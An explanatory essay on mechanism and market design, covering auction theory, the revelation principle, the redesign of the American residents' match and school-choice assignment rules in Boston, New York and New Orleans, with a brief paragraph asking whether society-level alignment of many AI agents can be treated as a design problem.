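# Market and Mechanism Design as Engineering for Social Goals, and Its Use for Populations of AI Agents

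## What a mechanism is, and how economists came to design them

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules so that people who pursue their own interests, and who know things the rule-maker does not, bring about an outcome the rule-maker wants. Market design is the practical discipline that grew out of this theory. Since the 1990s, economists have helped write the rules by which governments sell radio spectrum, school districts assign pupils, hospitals arrange kidney exchanges, and young American doctors find their first jobs. More recently, researchers have proposed the same approach for populations of AI agents, which are software systems that act for people or firms and deal with one another.

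### Basic terms, and an auction in which honesty is safe

A mechanism is a set of rules that sets what participants may report or do and what outcome follows. Auctions and elections are both mechanisms. In 1960, Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who founded the field, described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages to one another or to a centre, and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A participant's type is what she knows privately and the designer does not, such as how much she would pay for a painting.

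Suppose three bidders, Ana, Ben and Carla, value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. Each hands in a sealed bid. Under the second-price rule, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Ana wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while Ben and Carla pay nothing.

No bidder could have done better with a different bid. Ana's bid decides whether she wins, but Ben's bid sets the price she pays. If she had bid 9, she would still have paid 8. If she had bid 7, she would have lost a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. Ben could have won only by bidding above 10, and he would then have paid 10 for something he values at 8. In general, let v be a bidder's value and p the highest bid among her rivals. She wants to win if v is greater than p, because she gains v − p, and to lose if v is less than p. Bidding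 exactly v achieves this whatever p is, so she does not need to guess p.

A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the others do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for every participant. This definition covers only people who act alone, so a group may still gain by colluding. For example, if Ana pays Ben to stay at home, the price drops to 5.

Most familiar rules lack this property. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so Ana would gain nothing by winning with an honest bid of 10. She would like to bid just over 8, the highest rival bid, but she does not know what that bid is. To predict behaviour under such rules, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody can gain by changing only her own. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each participant has only beliefs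 about the others' types and chooses the strategy that does best on average given those beliefs. A designer who relies on equilibrium therefore assumes that people predict one another reasonably well, an assumption that strategy-proof rules do not need.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If Carla had received the painting for nothing, she could have sold it to Ana for 7 and both would have gained, so giving it to Carla would not have been Pareto efficient. Once Ana owns it, no such trade remains. Pareto efficiency does not measure fairness, since an outcome in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient.

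### Starting from the goal

Economists had traditionally taken the economic system as given and studied how it worked. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, treated the system itself as the unknown. The question had a political background in the debates of the 1930s and 1940s over whether socialism could work, where a major issue was whether a central authority could gather the information scattered among millions of people and use it well.

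*The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) explains that Hurwicz made such questions precise by separating three things: the environment, the goal and the rules. The environment consists of people's preferences, what they own at the start and what they can produce, none of which the designer can choose. The goal specifies which outcomes would be desirable in each possible environment. The designer controls only the rules. Hurwicz started from the goal and asked whether any rules have equilibria that achieve it across the whole class of environments, instead of taking a given institution and working out its effects.

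In 1972 Hurwicz considered a standard economy in which people exchange goods they already own. He imposed a participation constraint, which requires that each participant do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. He proved that no strategy-proof mechanism meeting this constraint always reaches a Pareto efficient outcome. The result applies to markets as much as to planning, because a trader in a market of limited size can also gain by misrepresenting what she wants.

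Academic mechanism design also requires that someone has already specified the game exactly. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point to the drafting of the United States constitution, where the delegates argued less about which outcomes they preferred than about which outcomes a proposed set of rules would produce. The delegates could not list every action open to future governments and citizens.

### The revelation principle

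The revelation principle lets a designer consider only direct mechanisms, in which participants report their types, instead of searching through every possible language of messages and number of rounds. For every equilibrium of every mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcomes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson later gave the principle its most general form.

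The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Myerson and Eric Maskin, contains a short proof:

1. Take any mechanism and an equilibrium in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t).
2. Place a centre in front of the old mechanism. The participant tells the centre a type t′, true or false, and the centre sends m(t′) for her.
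3. Suppose that a participant of type t could gain by reporting a false t′. She could then have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) in place of m(t), which contradicts the assumption that m(t) was her equilibrium choice.
4. She therefore has no reason to lie to the centre, and the outcomes are the same as before.

In the first-price auction, such a centre would take Ana's honest report of 10 and submit for her the lower bid she would have chosen herself.

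The principle is most useful for proving limits, because if no honest direct mechanism can achieve a result, no mechanism can. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) illustrates this with the sale of a piano, where the owner and the buyer each know only their own valuation. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under voluntary participation, no mechanism can ensure that the piano is sold exactly when the buyer values it more. Suppose that each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best attainable result comes from a double auction, in which both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The owner asks for too much and the buyer offers too little, so they trade only if the buyer's valuation is higher by at least 1/4. A short calculation shows that 44 percent of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the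 least valuable ones, so 84 percent of the possible gains remain.

Honesty is an equilibrium in a direct mechanism, but it may not be the only one. The same double auction has infinitely many other equilibria, and in the worst of them nobody gains anything. Maskin responded to this problem in 1977 by studying when all of a mechanism's equilibria are good. People may also object to handing their full preferences to a central body even when they have nothing to gain by lying, which the proof does not account for.

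### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and two ways around it

Playing an equilibrium can be demanding for participants, so designers prefer strategy-proof rules where they exist. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that such rules are rare. If a group must choose among three or more alternatives, each alternative can win under some combination of reports, and members may rank the alternatives in any order, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which the outcome is always the favourite of one person chosen in advance.

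This rules out a voting system, other than dictatorship, in which every voter can safely be honest in every situation. Under plurality voting, for example, someone who supports a third candidate with no chance of winning does better to vote for whichever of the two leading candidates they prefer. The theorem does not establish how often voters could gain by voting dishonestly or whether they would notice when they could.

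Both ways around the theorem drop its assumption that participants may have any preferences. One way is to use money. If people can pay and receive money, and a given payment matters equally to them whatever else happens, the designer can use payments to align each person's interests with the group's. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s how to do this for public goods, such as a bridge. Economists had expected people to understate how much they valued such goods in order to pay less.

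Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are now neighbours who value a footbridge at 10, 8 and 5, and the bridge costs 20. Under the simplest version of the Clarke–Groves mechanism, they build it if their reported values add up to more than the cost, and each then pays the cost minus the sum of the other two reports. Honest reports add up to 23, so they build. Ana pays 20 − 13 = 7, Ben pays 5 and Carla pays 2. Each is 3 better off, which is also the surplus the bridge creates for the whole group. Since each person's gain equals the group's, nobody profits by misreporting to change the decision. But the payments total only 14, so someone has to cover the other 6. Other versions collect too much, and returning the excess to the neighbours would undo the incentive to be honest.

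Where payments are unwelcome, as with school places or kidneys, designers look for settings in which preferences have a known structure. For example, three colleagues might have to agree on an office temperature. Each has an ideal and likes a temperature less the further it is from that ideal. The rule is to choose the middle of their three reports, so if their ideals are 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the room is set to 20. The colleague who wants 23 cannot raise the temperature by reporting 30, and reporting below 20 would only make the room colder. Job assignments often have a helpful structure too, because most applicants care only about which job they get, not who gets the others. Economists had their first large chance to use this structure in the market for new doctors.

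### The residents' match

Hospital residencies, the first jobs of American doctors, date from around 1900. Hospitals at first made offers near graduation, but competition for good students led them to make offers a little earlier each year. By the 1940s they were appointing students two full years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. In 1945 the medical schools stopped offers from moving earlier by withholding transcripts and references until an agreed date. Problems then arose after the offers went out. A student who had one offer and was on the waiting list for a better one put off answering as long as she could, so waiting lists hardly moved. At the deadline, people made hasty decisions that they often regretted and sometimes did not honour. Alvin Roth, who led the later redesign of this market, recounts this history in *The Economist as Engineer* (2002).

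In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports from all participants and computes the assignment. Students and hospitals still interviewed one another, then submitted ranked lists. From 1951 into the 1970s the clearinghouse filled more than 95 percent of positions. Roth later showed that its procedure was equivalent to deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In the version where applicants make the offers, each applicant applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally holds the applicants it likes best, up to the number of its places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to the next hospital on their lists, and a hospital may drop an applicant it was holding for a new one it prefers. When there are no more rejections, the provisional assignments become final.

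The result is a stable matching, which means that nobody has a partner they would refuse, and no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. No such pair exists because if Ana prefers some hospital to the one she got, she has already applied there, and it turned her down for people it ranked higher. When applicants make the offers, honesty is a dominant strategy for them, and each gets the best place she could have in any stable matching. No procedure that always yields a stable matching can make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. In the version the profession adopted in 1951, the hospitals made the offers.

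Stability matters because an unstable assignment gives people a reason to arrange matches outside the system. An applicant can find out with a couple of phone calls whether a hospital she prefers would take her. British regions tried different procedures for placing new doctors, which provided something close to a natural comparison. The stable procedures in Edinburgh and Cardiff lasted. Four of the six regional procedures that did not produce stable matchings failed. The two that survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, served the smallest markets, each limited to the graduates of a single medical school.

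Regions differ in many ways besides their algorithms, so John Kagel and Roth compared the algorithms in a laboratory experiment. Six people played firms and six played workers. A match could earn a player between $4 and $16, minus $2 for matching two periods early or $1 for matching one period early. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, the players were losing about $8 per market to early deals, out of a possible $24. The experimenters then introduced either Edinburgh's stable procedure or the unstable one that Newcastle had abandoned. The choice of procedure made no difference in the first five rounds, but by the last five, early matching had fallen only under Edinburgh's. A game with twelve players is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a national labour market, but it counters the suspicion that Edinburgh's procedure succeeded for some local reason.

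### Couples, and the crisis of the 1990s

Participation in the American match slipped in the 1970s, most noticeably among the growing number of married couples who wanted two jobs in the same city. The clearinghouse at first required each couple to name a leading member, placed that person, and then looked for a job nearby for the other. A couple might get one excellent job and one poor one in Boston when two hospitals in New York would have hired them, so many couples made their own arrangements. From 1983 couples could rank pairs of jobs, and they returned to the match. But Roth proved in 1984 that a stable matching may not exist when couples take part.

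In the mid-1990s students lost confidence in the match. They suspected that it favoured hospitals and talked about ranking hospitals strategically or avoiding the system. Student organisations and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen took up the complaint. In autumn 1995 the board of the match commissioned a new algorithm, which Roth and Peranson (1999) describe in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*.

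None of the theorems about simple matching markets held for the real one. Ordinary deferred acceptance works because a hospital rejects an applicant only when it has someone better, and so never regrets a rejection. When couples apply together, a hospital can come to regret one. Suppose a hospital turns Carla away to make room for one member of a couple, and another hospital then drops the other member. The couple moves on to its next pair of jobs, leaving the first hospital with an empty place that it would rather have given to Carla. The new algorithm therefore finds such cases and repairs them one at a time, with applicants making the offers. No theorem guaranteed that the repairs would end, but when the designers ran the procedure on the lists from earlier years, it found a stable matching every time. It probably helped that couples made up only about 4 percent of applicants.

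Roth and Peranson also used computation to settle the dispute over which side should make the offers. In the five years they examined, each with more than 20,000 applicants, the choice changed the result for between 14 and 21 applicants a year. But if applicants and hospitals had already learned to game the old system, their submitted lists would hide the real scope for manipulation. The designers therefore simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When 500 workers ranked all of 500 firms at random, over 90 percent of the workers could end up in different jobs in different stable matchings. When each worker ranked only a few firms, the differences between stable matchings shrank rapidly as the market grew. Doctors also submit short lists, because they rank only the programmes that interviewed them. Whether it is safe to submit an honest list in this market therefore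 depends in part on the cost of interviews, and Roth warned that cheaper electronic communication might change that.

### Market design as engineering

Drawing on this work, Roth argued that design carries a "responsibility for detail". He compared it to building a bridge, where the simple physical model has rigid beams and no force but gravity, but the real structure also has to cope with wind, soil and metal fatigue. As a theorist in 1984, he could simply observe that a stable matching might not exist, but as a designer he needed an algorithm that would perform well anyway. He knew from theory what could go wrong, and he used computation and experiments to learn how often and how badly.

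Roth also described the conditions under which designers work. They delivered designs for the doctors' match, the spectrum auctions and the new electricity markets only about a year after being commissioned. They could borrow from the history of related markets and adjust their rules after early experience. Adopting a design is also at least partly a political process. In California, economists designed some parts of the electricity market while other parts stayed under regulation, and the combination brought utilities to the verge of bankruptcy when wholesale prices rose far above the prices they could charge consumers. For the match, Roth posted interim reports on a website and met the student and hospital groups, but the board made the final decision. It adopted the algorithm in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998. The finding that so few assignments depended on who made the offers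 largely prevented the bitter fight people had expected, because it meant that the version favouring applicants would leave hospitals almost no worse off.

Roth called it "unanticipated good luck" that the simple theory closely fitted a market that did not meet its assumptions. He also judged that the new match ran smoothly, but he was assessing his own design after a few years. There is good evidence that stable clearinghouses keep participants inside the system and stop early hiring, but it does not cover pay, which hospitals set before the match, or whether patients received better care.

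In the 1940s, each hospital that made its offers earlier served its own interest competently, but together the hospitals produced a market that served almost nobody. A similar problem could arise with AI. Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its user or developer wants. Society-level alignment means that the combined effect of many AI systems, and of the institutions around them, serves people's interests. A population of agents could have intent alignment without society-level alignment, and some writers fear that people could be gradually disempowered even if every system obeyed. The medical profession dealt with its problem by changing the rules that every hospital and student faced. It had a goal it could state exactly, participants who could express their wishes as ranked lists, and a central body whose assignments most of them accepted. Can society-level alignment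 be treated as a design problem of this kind?

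## Fairness as a formal condition: assigning pupils to schools

The doctors' match aimed at an assignment that hospitals and graduates would not want to leave. School districts that let families choose among public schools have a goal that is harder to state. Popular schools cannot take every child who applies, and parents whose child is turned away want to know that the district decided fairly. Economists defined "fairly" precisely by reusing the stability condition from the doctors' match. This definition let them compare assignment rules and prove theorems about them, but it covers only part of what people want from a fair school system.

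### From stability to justified envy

Gale and Shapley (1962) defined a stable matching in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, where they treated colleges as participants with preferences. In *School Choice* (2003), Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez argued that public schools are different because their places are for pupils to use, and a school should not turn a child away because of her personality or ability. Each school in their model therefore has a priority order over pupils, which follows from state or local law, instead of preferences. Typical laws favour children who have a sibling at the school, live within walking distance, or need a bilingual programme that the school offers. A lottery usually breaks ties.

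A priority order has the same mathematical form as a college's preferences, so stability can also be applied to school choice, where it is interpreted as fairness. A pupil has justified envy if she prefers another school to her own and that school admitted someone with lower priority there. A stable matching has no justified envy, no empty place that a pupil prefers to her own, and no pupil at a school she would refuse. A violation in the doctors' market gave an applicant and a hospital a reason to make a private deal, while in school choice it gives a family a grievance against the district.

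Families had already taken similar grievances to court. In a Wisconsin case from 2000, a district had refused a boy for lack of space after admitting three continuing pupils for whom it had no space either. State law required a random draw when applicants outnumbered places, and the court found the refusal arbitrary. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Mississippi overruled a district that had refused a transfer under an unwritten policy. Both courts asked whether the district had followed a rule that existed beforehand and applied to everyone, which is much the same as the economists' condition.

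A simple lottery would not meet the fairness condition. Universities commonly assign dormitory rooms by putting students in a random order and letting each in turn choose from the rooms that are left. Economists call this rule a serial dictatorship, and it is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. But it would use the same order for every school, whereas the law may give a child the highest priority at one school and the lowest at another.

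### Two rules on one example

In an example Roth devised in 1982, three pupils apply to three schools with one place each. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez used it to show why the choice of assignment rule matters.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1's preferences | B | A | C |
| Pupil 2's preferences | A | B | C |
| Pupil 3's preferences | A | B | C |
| Priority order at school A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
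| Priority order at school B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Priority order at school C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Deferred acceptance works as it did for the doctors, with pupils making the applications and priorities taking the place of the hospitals' rankings:

1. Pupil 1 applies to B, and pupils 2 and 3 apply to A. School A provisionally holds pupil 3, who has the higher priority there, and rejects pupil 2. School B holds pupil 1.
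2. Pupil 2 applies to B, where she has top priority. School B drops pupil 1 to make room for her.
3. Pupil 1 applies to A, where he has top priority. School A drops pupil 3.
4. Pupil 3 applies to B, which rejects her because pupil 2 has higher priority.
5. Pupil 3 applies to C, which has a free place. There are no more rejections, so the assignments become final.

Pupil 1 ends up at A, pupil 2 at B and pupil 3 at C. Nobody has justified envy, because every place that a pupil would have preferred went to someone with higher priority at that school. Yet pupils 1 and 2 each hold the place that the other wants. If they swapped, both would have their first choice and pupil 3 would still be at C. They lost their first choices because pupil 3 applied to A. Her application pushed out pupil 2, who pushed out pupil 1, who then pushed out pupil 3, so she gained nothing from applying.

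No rule can guarantee both Pareto efficiency and freedom from justified envy for every set of preferences and priorities. In this example, pupil 1 has top priority at A, so he would have justified envy unless he got A or B, which he prefers to A. By the same reasoning, pupil 2 must also get A or B, which leaves C for pupil 3. If pupil 2 gets A, pupil 3 has justified envy, since she wants A and has higher priority there than pupil 2. The only assignment free of justified envy therefore gives A to pupil 1, B to pupil 2 and C to pupil 3, and it is not Pareto efficient. As in the doctors' match, deferred acceptance still gives each applicant the best place she could have in any stable matching.

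The alternative that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed, top trading cycles, treats priority at a school as an opportunity that a pupil may trade for a place elsewhere:

1. Each pupil points to her favourite school, and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. Pupil 1 points to B, B points to pupil 2, pupil 2 points to A, and A points back to pupil 1. These four form a loop, or cycle. Each pupil in the loop gets the school she points to, so pupil 1 gets B and pupil 2 gets A. Both leave with their places.
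2. Only pupil 3 and school C remain. They point to each other, and pupil 3 gets C.

There is always at least one loop, because following the arrows through a finite number of pupils and schools must eventually lead back to one already visited. A school with many places stays in the process until all of them are filled. The outcome is always Pareto efficient. Pupils who leave in the first round get their favourite school. Those who leave in the second get their favourite among the schools that still have room, so they could do better only by taking a place from someone who left earlier, and the same holds in every later round.

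In the example, trading gives pupils 1 and 2 their first choices and leaves pupil 3 where she was. But pupil 3 now has justified envy at A, because it admitted the pupil with the lowest priority. Both rules are strategy-proof for pupils, so that property is no reason to prefer either one. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez left the choice to policy makers. Turkish law, for instance, requires that university places follow the results of a central examination without exception, which calls for deferred acceptance. In Columbus, Ohio, many pupils had a guaranteed place at their local school and everyone else depended on a lottery. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez thought trading cycles might be more attractive there, because any justified envy would result from the lottery.

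### What the condition does not promise

If an assignment has no justified envy, the district has applied its priorities consistently. Suppose that school A gives priority to families who live nearby, and that houses near A are expensive. Pupil 1 lives next door, and pupil 3's parents cannot afford to. Under deferred acceptance pupil 3 has no justified envy, but someone who cares about equal opportunity would ask whether she ever had a fair chance of getting that priority. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez began their paper by noting that wealthy parents already had school choice, since they could move house or pay for a private school. A priority for nearby families preserves part of that advantage within the choice system.

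A district can satisfy the fairness condition and still have segregated schools, so districts that wanted integration added quotas. Boston used racial quotas until 1999. Minneapolis allowed each group's share of a school's pupils to differ from its share of the district's pupils by up to 15 percentage points. If 60 percent of the district's pupils belonged to the majority group, a school with 100 places could take at most 75 majority and 55 minority pupils. Deferred acceptance can accommodate such limits. Once a group's quota at a school is full, the school rejects further applicants from that group and goes on considering the others. Quotas require a weaker fairness condition, under which a pupil may lose a place to someone with lower priority only if the two belong to different groups and the quota for the pupil's own group is full.

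The condition is even further from guaranteeing equal outcomes. In the example, some pupil has to attend C, and if C is a bad school, no rule for assigning places will make it better.

### New York after 2003

New York City was the first district to adopt a system developed from this research. About 80,000 children apply to its regular high schools each year. Under the old system, each child could apply to five of more than 600 programmes. Schools decided separately whom to admit, and the city ran three rounds of offers and replies. Some children received several offers and held one while waiting for a better one, so places came free slowly. Schools could see how each applicant had ranked them, and some advertised that they would consider only children who ranked them first. Some schools also hid places to fill later with pupils they preferred. The deputy schools chancellor gave the example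 of a school that had room for 100 new pupils but declared only 40 places.

For applications in autumn 2003, the city let children rank up to 12 programmes and stopped showing schools the rankings. A computer assigned places by deferred acceptance, using a single lottery to break ties. Children without a place after the main round could rank the programmes that still had vacancies, and officials placed those still unassigned case by case.

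Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, compared the last year of the old system with the first year of the new one. They followed about 70,000 pupils under the old system and 67,000 under the new one, from application to enrolment. Abdulkadiroğlu and Pathak had advised the city on the design.

| | Old system, 2002–03 | New system, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
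| Pupils whom officials placed after all other rounds | 37% | 11% |
| Pupils who enrolled at a different city school from the one assigned | 18.6% | 11.4% |
| Pupils who left the city's public schools | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Average distance to assigned school | 3.36 miles | 4.05 miles |

In the first round of the old system, half the applicants received no offer, while 18 percent received two or more. Officials sent most of the children still unplaced at the end to schools near their homes, which were often unlike the schools they had asked for. The average journey to school therefore became longer under the new system.

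Longer journeys are a drawback, so the researchers estimated whether better placements made up for them. They used the ranked lists from the new system, which they assumed were honest, to infer how much further a child would travel for a school she liked better. They then placed each system on a scale, with the assignment of every child to the nearest school with room at the bottom, and the assignment that would maximise average satisfaction if schools' priorities did not matter at the top. The average child would have been willing to travel 19 miles further to move from the bottom to the top. The new system achieved 80 percent of this range. The old one achieved about 35 percent, even on the generous assumption that families had made the best strategic choices they could. Since real journeys averaged about four miles, the figures are more useful for comparing systems than as literal distances.

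Test scores and graduation rates also rose most among the kinds of pupils whom officials had been most likely to place under the old system, with graduation increasing by nearly 10 percent among the likeliest of all. Because the study compared two successive year groups, it cannot rule out other causes, and the city was opening many small high schools at the time. But the researchers found few other changes in the pupils or the schools on offer, and the gains were largest among the pupils whom the old system had harmed most.

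Most of the gain came from coordination. One simulation with data from the new system kept all 12 choices but allowed only three rounds of applications, and about half of the pupils were left without a place. With unlimited rounds but only five choices, about a quarter were left without one. Trading cycles would also have computed a single offer for each child without rounds of letters. The New York results are therefore good evidence for a clearinghouse, but weaker evidence on whether a city should put preventing justified envy ahead of efficiency.

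The study estimated how much pupils lost by that choice. About 10,900 could have moved to schools they preferred without making any other pupil worse off, if the city had accepted justified envy. The loss was equivalent to only 0.6 miles of travel when averaged over all pupils, but to three or four miles for each pupil who would have moved. In exchange, ruling out justified envy gave schools less reason to make private arrangements with pupils they had ranked highly. This mattered in New York because many schools there had preferences over pupils, contrary to the simple model. In 2003–04, 208 of 558 programmes screened applicants individually on criteria such as grades, attendance, interviews and essays. At those programmes, the absence of justified envy means that no pupil lost a place to someone the school had ranked lower, whether or not the ranking itself was a good one.

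Every group in the study gained on average, but by different amounts. Assuming families ranked schools honestly under both systems, pupils with low mathematics scores gained the equivalent of 10.6 miles and those with high scores 8.9. White pupils gained 15.5 miles and Black pupils 9.0. Pupils from the richest quarter of neighbourhoods gained 12.0 miles and those from the poorest quarter 8.8. Much of the difference by race and income came from Staten Island, a wealthier borough with more white residents, where the old system had worked especially badly. The reform helped pupils whom the old system had served poorly, but they were not always the city's most disadvantaged.

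### Why New Orleans gave up trading cycles

In 2012 the Recovery School District in New Orleans, which had come to oversee most of the city's schools after Hurricane Katrina, merged admissions to its charter schools and traditional public schools into one system, called OneApp. Officials chose trading cycles because they wanted as many pupils as possible to get their first choice. Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues (2017), in *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice*, knew of no other place that had used the rule. After one year the district replaced trading cycles with deferred acceptance.

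The researchers, some of whom had ties to the institute that helped design OneApp, report three reasons. First, the district hoped to bring in schools that auditioned applicants for music, arts and sports programmes, and these schools might have bypassed a system that denied them pupils they wanted and who wanted to come. Second, staff found it hard to explain to a parent why another child had got a place, because under trading cycles the reason might involve a chain of exchanges among families the parent had never met. Under deferred acceptance, they could say that the other child had higher priority at that school. Third, the system now included private schools in a state voucher programme, and the state's education department thought that justified envy might expose it to legal challenge.

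Boston had rejected trading cycles earlier. A task force there recommended the rule after reading the academic literature, partly because it seemed to leave more room for choice. The final report of 2005 recommended deferred acceptance instead, on the grounds that trading would draw attention away from the purposes for which the district had granted priorities. A district gives siblings priority so that they can attend the same school, but under trading cycles a child can use a sibling's presence at one school to get a place at another.

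New Orleans gave up few first choices by switching to deferred acceptance. Simulations compared both rules on the city's application data for two entry grades, which averaged 1,196 applicants each. Trading cycles gave 772 of them their first choice, and deferred acceptance gave 762. Under trading cycles 158 pupils had justified envy, and under deferred acceptance none did. The three-pupil example makes trading cycles look better than they did in these simulations. They left 222 pupils without a place, five more than deferred acceptance, so some pupils must have done worse under trading cycles. Trading cycles always produce a Pareto efficient outcome, but some pupils may still prefer their places under deferred acceptance.

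A city that requires efficiency still has a reason to prefer trading cycles to a plain lottery. Abdulkadiroǧlu, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*, proved that when each school has one place, no other strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule has less justified envy than trading cycles in every case. In the New Orleans simulations, a serial dictatorship left 213 pupils with justified envy.

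### The goal behind the condition

The Boston report considered the reasons for each school's priority order, but the formal model includes only the order itself. *Revising the school choice problem* objects that this leaves out crucial information, and that the resulting rules treat pupils differently in ways that are hard to justify. In the three-pupil example, pupil 3 comes before pupil 2 at school A, perhaps because she has a brother there or perhaps because she drew a better lottery number. Deferred acceptance treats the two cases alike, even though in the second a random draw prevents two other children from swapping into their first choices. In New York, about 2,300 pupils could have moved to schools they preferred without harming anyone or violating any priority except those set by lottery number. But no rule that always finds such improvements can also be strategy-proof, so to get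 them the city would have had to give up the guarantee that pupils can safely report their true preferences.

Zoë Hitzig argued more broadly in *The Normative Gap* (2020) that there is a gap between the formal conditions designers work with and the ideas of justice a policy is meant to serve. She compared mechanism design with ideal theory in political philosophy, which works out principles for a society that lacks many of the injustices of real ones. On this view, because real families start with very unequal housing, information and time, a district deciding whether to use a rule proven free of justified envy still needs an argument that this condition serves justice in its particular city.

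San Francisco's school board approved a version of trading cycles in 2010, but district staff appear never to have put it into practice, and the district declined to publish the algorithm it used. The board later voted to replace its choice system altogether. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Samantha Robertson, Tonya Nguyen and Niloufar Salehi, 2021) reports that families found the system frustrating and that it had not promoted educational equity. The paper traces part of the failure to assumptions about families' priorities, constraints and goals, which overlooked the obstacles that many families, especially poorer ones, faced in taking part. The study is better evidence about how families experience choice systems than about the merits of any particular algorithm.

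Designers can reply, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's paper already does, that legislatures, courts and school boards set the priorities and decide how much justified envy matters, not economists. If the public wants more integrated schools, it can add quotas or change the priorities. Boston and New Orleans support this reply, since officials in both cities weighed the formal properties against their own purposes and overruled a recommendation or reversed a decision. The reply is less convincing for San Francisco, because a new priority order can move a child up the list at a school her parents have ranked but does little for parents who lack the time to visit schools or never learn which ones are worth ranking.

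## Making honest answers safe: strategy-proof rules and how people use them

Deferred acceptance and trading cycles treat priorities differently, but under either rule a family can safely rank schools in its true order of preference. Many American districts used a rule without this property. Boston assigned more than 75,000 pupils with it between 1999 and 2005, then dropped it because it put families who ranked schools honestly at a disadvantage.

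### First choices first

The Boston mechanism is designed to give as many pupils as possible their first choice. In the first round, each school admits the pupils who listed it first, in order of priority, until it runs out of places or applicants. These admissions are final, whereas under deferred acceptance they are provisional. In the second round, the district considers the second choices of the pupils still without a place, and so on down the lists.

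In the three-pupil example, pupil 1 likes B best, while pupils 2 and 3 both like A best and B second. Pupil 2 has the highest priority at B and the lowest at A. If all three report honestly, the rule works as follows:

1. Pupil 1 applies to B and gets it. Pupils 2 and 3 apply to A, which admits pupil 3 because she has the higher priority there.
2. Pupil 2's second choice is B, but B is already full.
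3. Pupil 2 gets her third choice, C.

If pupil 2 had listed B first, she would have got it, because she has priority over pupil 1 there. She lost that priority by trying for A first. Under deferred acceptance, she could have tried for A first and still got B, because B would have dropped pupil 1 when pupil 2 applied.

If pupil 2 learns this and lists B first, she gets B, pupil 3 still gets A, and pupil 1 ends up at C. But pupil 1 has the highest priority at A, so he could have protected himself the same way by listing A first. Then pupil 1 would get A, pupil 2 would get B and pupil 3 would get C, which is the assignment deferred acceptance produces from honest lists. Here the old rule reaches that assignment only if two families misreport and both guess correctly what the others will do.

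### How Boston's parents learned the game

The district itself encouraged parents to be strategic, telling them in its school guide for 2004 that they would have a better chance of getting their "first choice" if they considered less popular schools. A group of about 180 parents, the West Zone Parents Group, met before each admissions season to discuss tactics. According to the minutes of an October 2003 meeting, the group recommended that a family either put first a school it liked that few others wanted, or gamble on a popular school and put a less popular one second for safety. In their emails, members tried to work out how many younger siblings would enter a school that year and whether it was still safe to list that school second.

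Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues recall in *The Boston Public School Match* that the reform began when a *Boston Globe* reporter contacted economists after Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez had published their analysis of the rule. In October 2003 the district invited four of the economists to a meeting, where officials at first doubted that parents would misstate their preferences. The officials named the Lyndon as the most popular elementary school. When the economists asked whether every family nearby listed it first, the officials said of course not, because you could not get in without priority.

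The district then gave the economists its data and asked them to prove the point. Nobody could observe families' true preferences, so Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for a mistake they could identify from the submitted lists alone. They called a school overdemanded if more pupils listed it first than it had places. Such a school fills up in the first round, so a family that lists it second wastes its second choice. Many families evidently knew this. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 pupils listed it first but only 45 listed it second.

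Others did not know. Of the 15,135 pupils in the study, who applied for places in 2001–02, 2,910 listed overdemanded schools as both their first and second choices. The rule left 782 of these pupils without a place at any school on their list, and 63 of the 782 would have got one if they had deleted their second choice. That is a small number, but it covers only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. The mistake was especially common at schools that took pupils from the whole city. At the Timilty middle school, 618 pupils listed the school first for 263 places, so the 536 who listed it second had no chance of getting in. The economists suggested that parents interested in these schools had no neighbourhood group to warn them.

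None of this was visible in the district's own statistics. Between 77 and 86 percent of applicants in the main entry grades got the school they listed first, but many may have listed it because they expected to get in.

In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended deferred acceptance. His main argument was that families could list their true choices without hurting their chances at any of those schools. He added that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. His staff also argued that they could give every parent the same simple and correct advice, and could use the lists to learn which schools families actually preferred. Under the old rule, a school that few families listed might have been a bad school or only one that was hard to get into.

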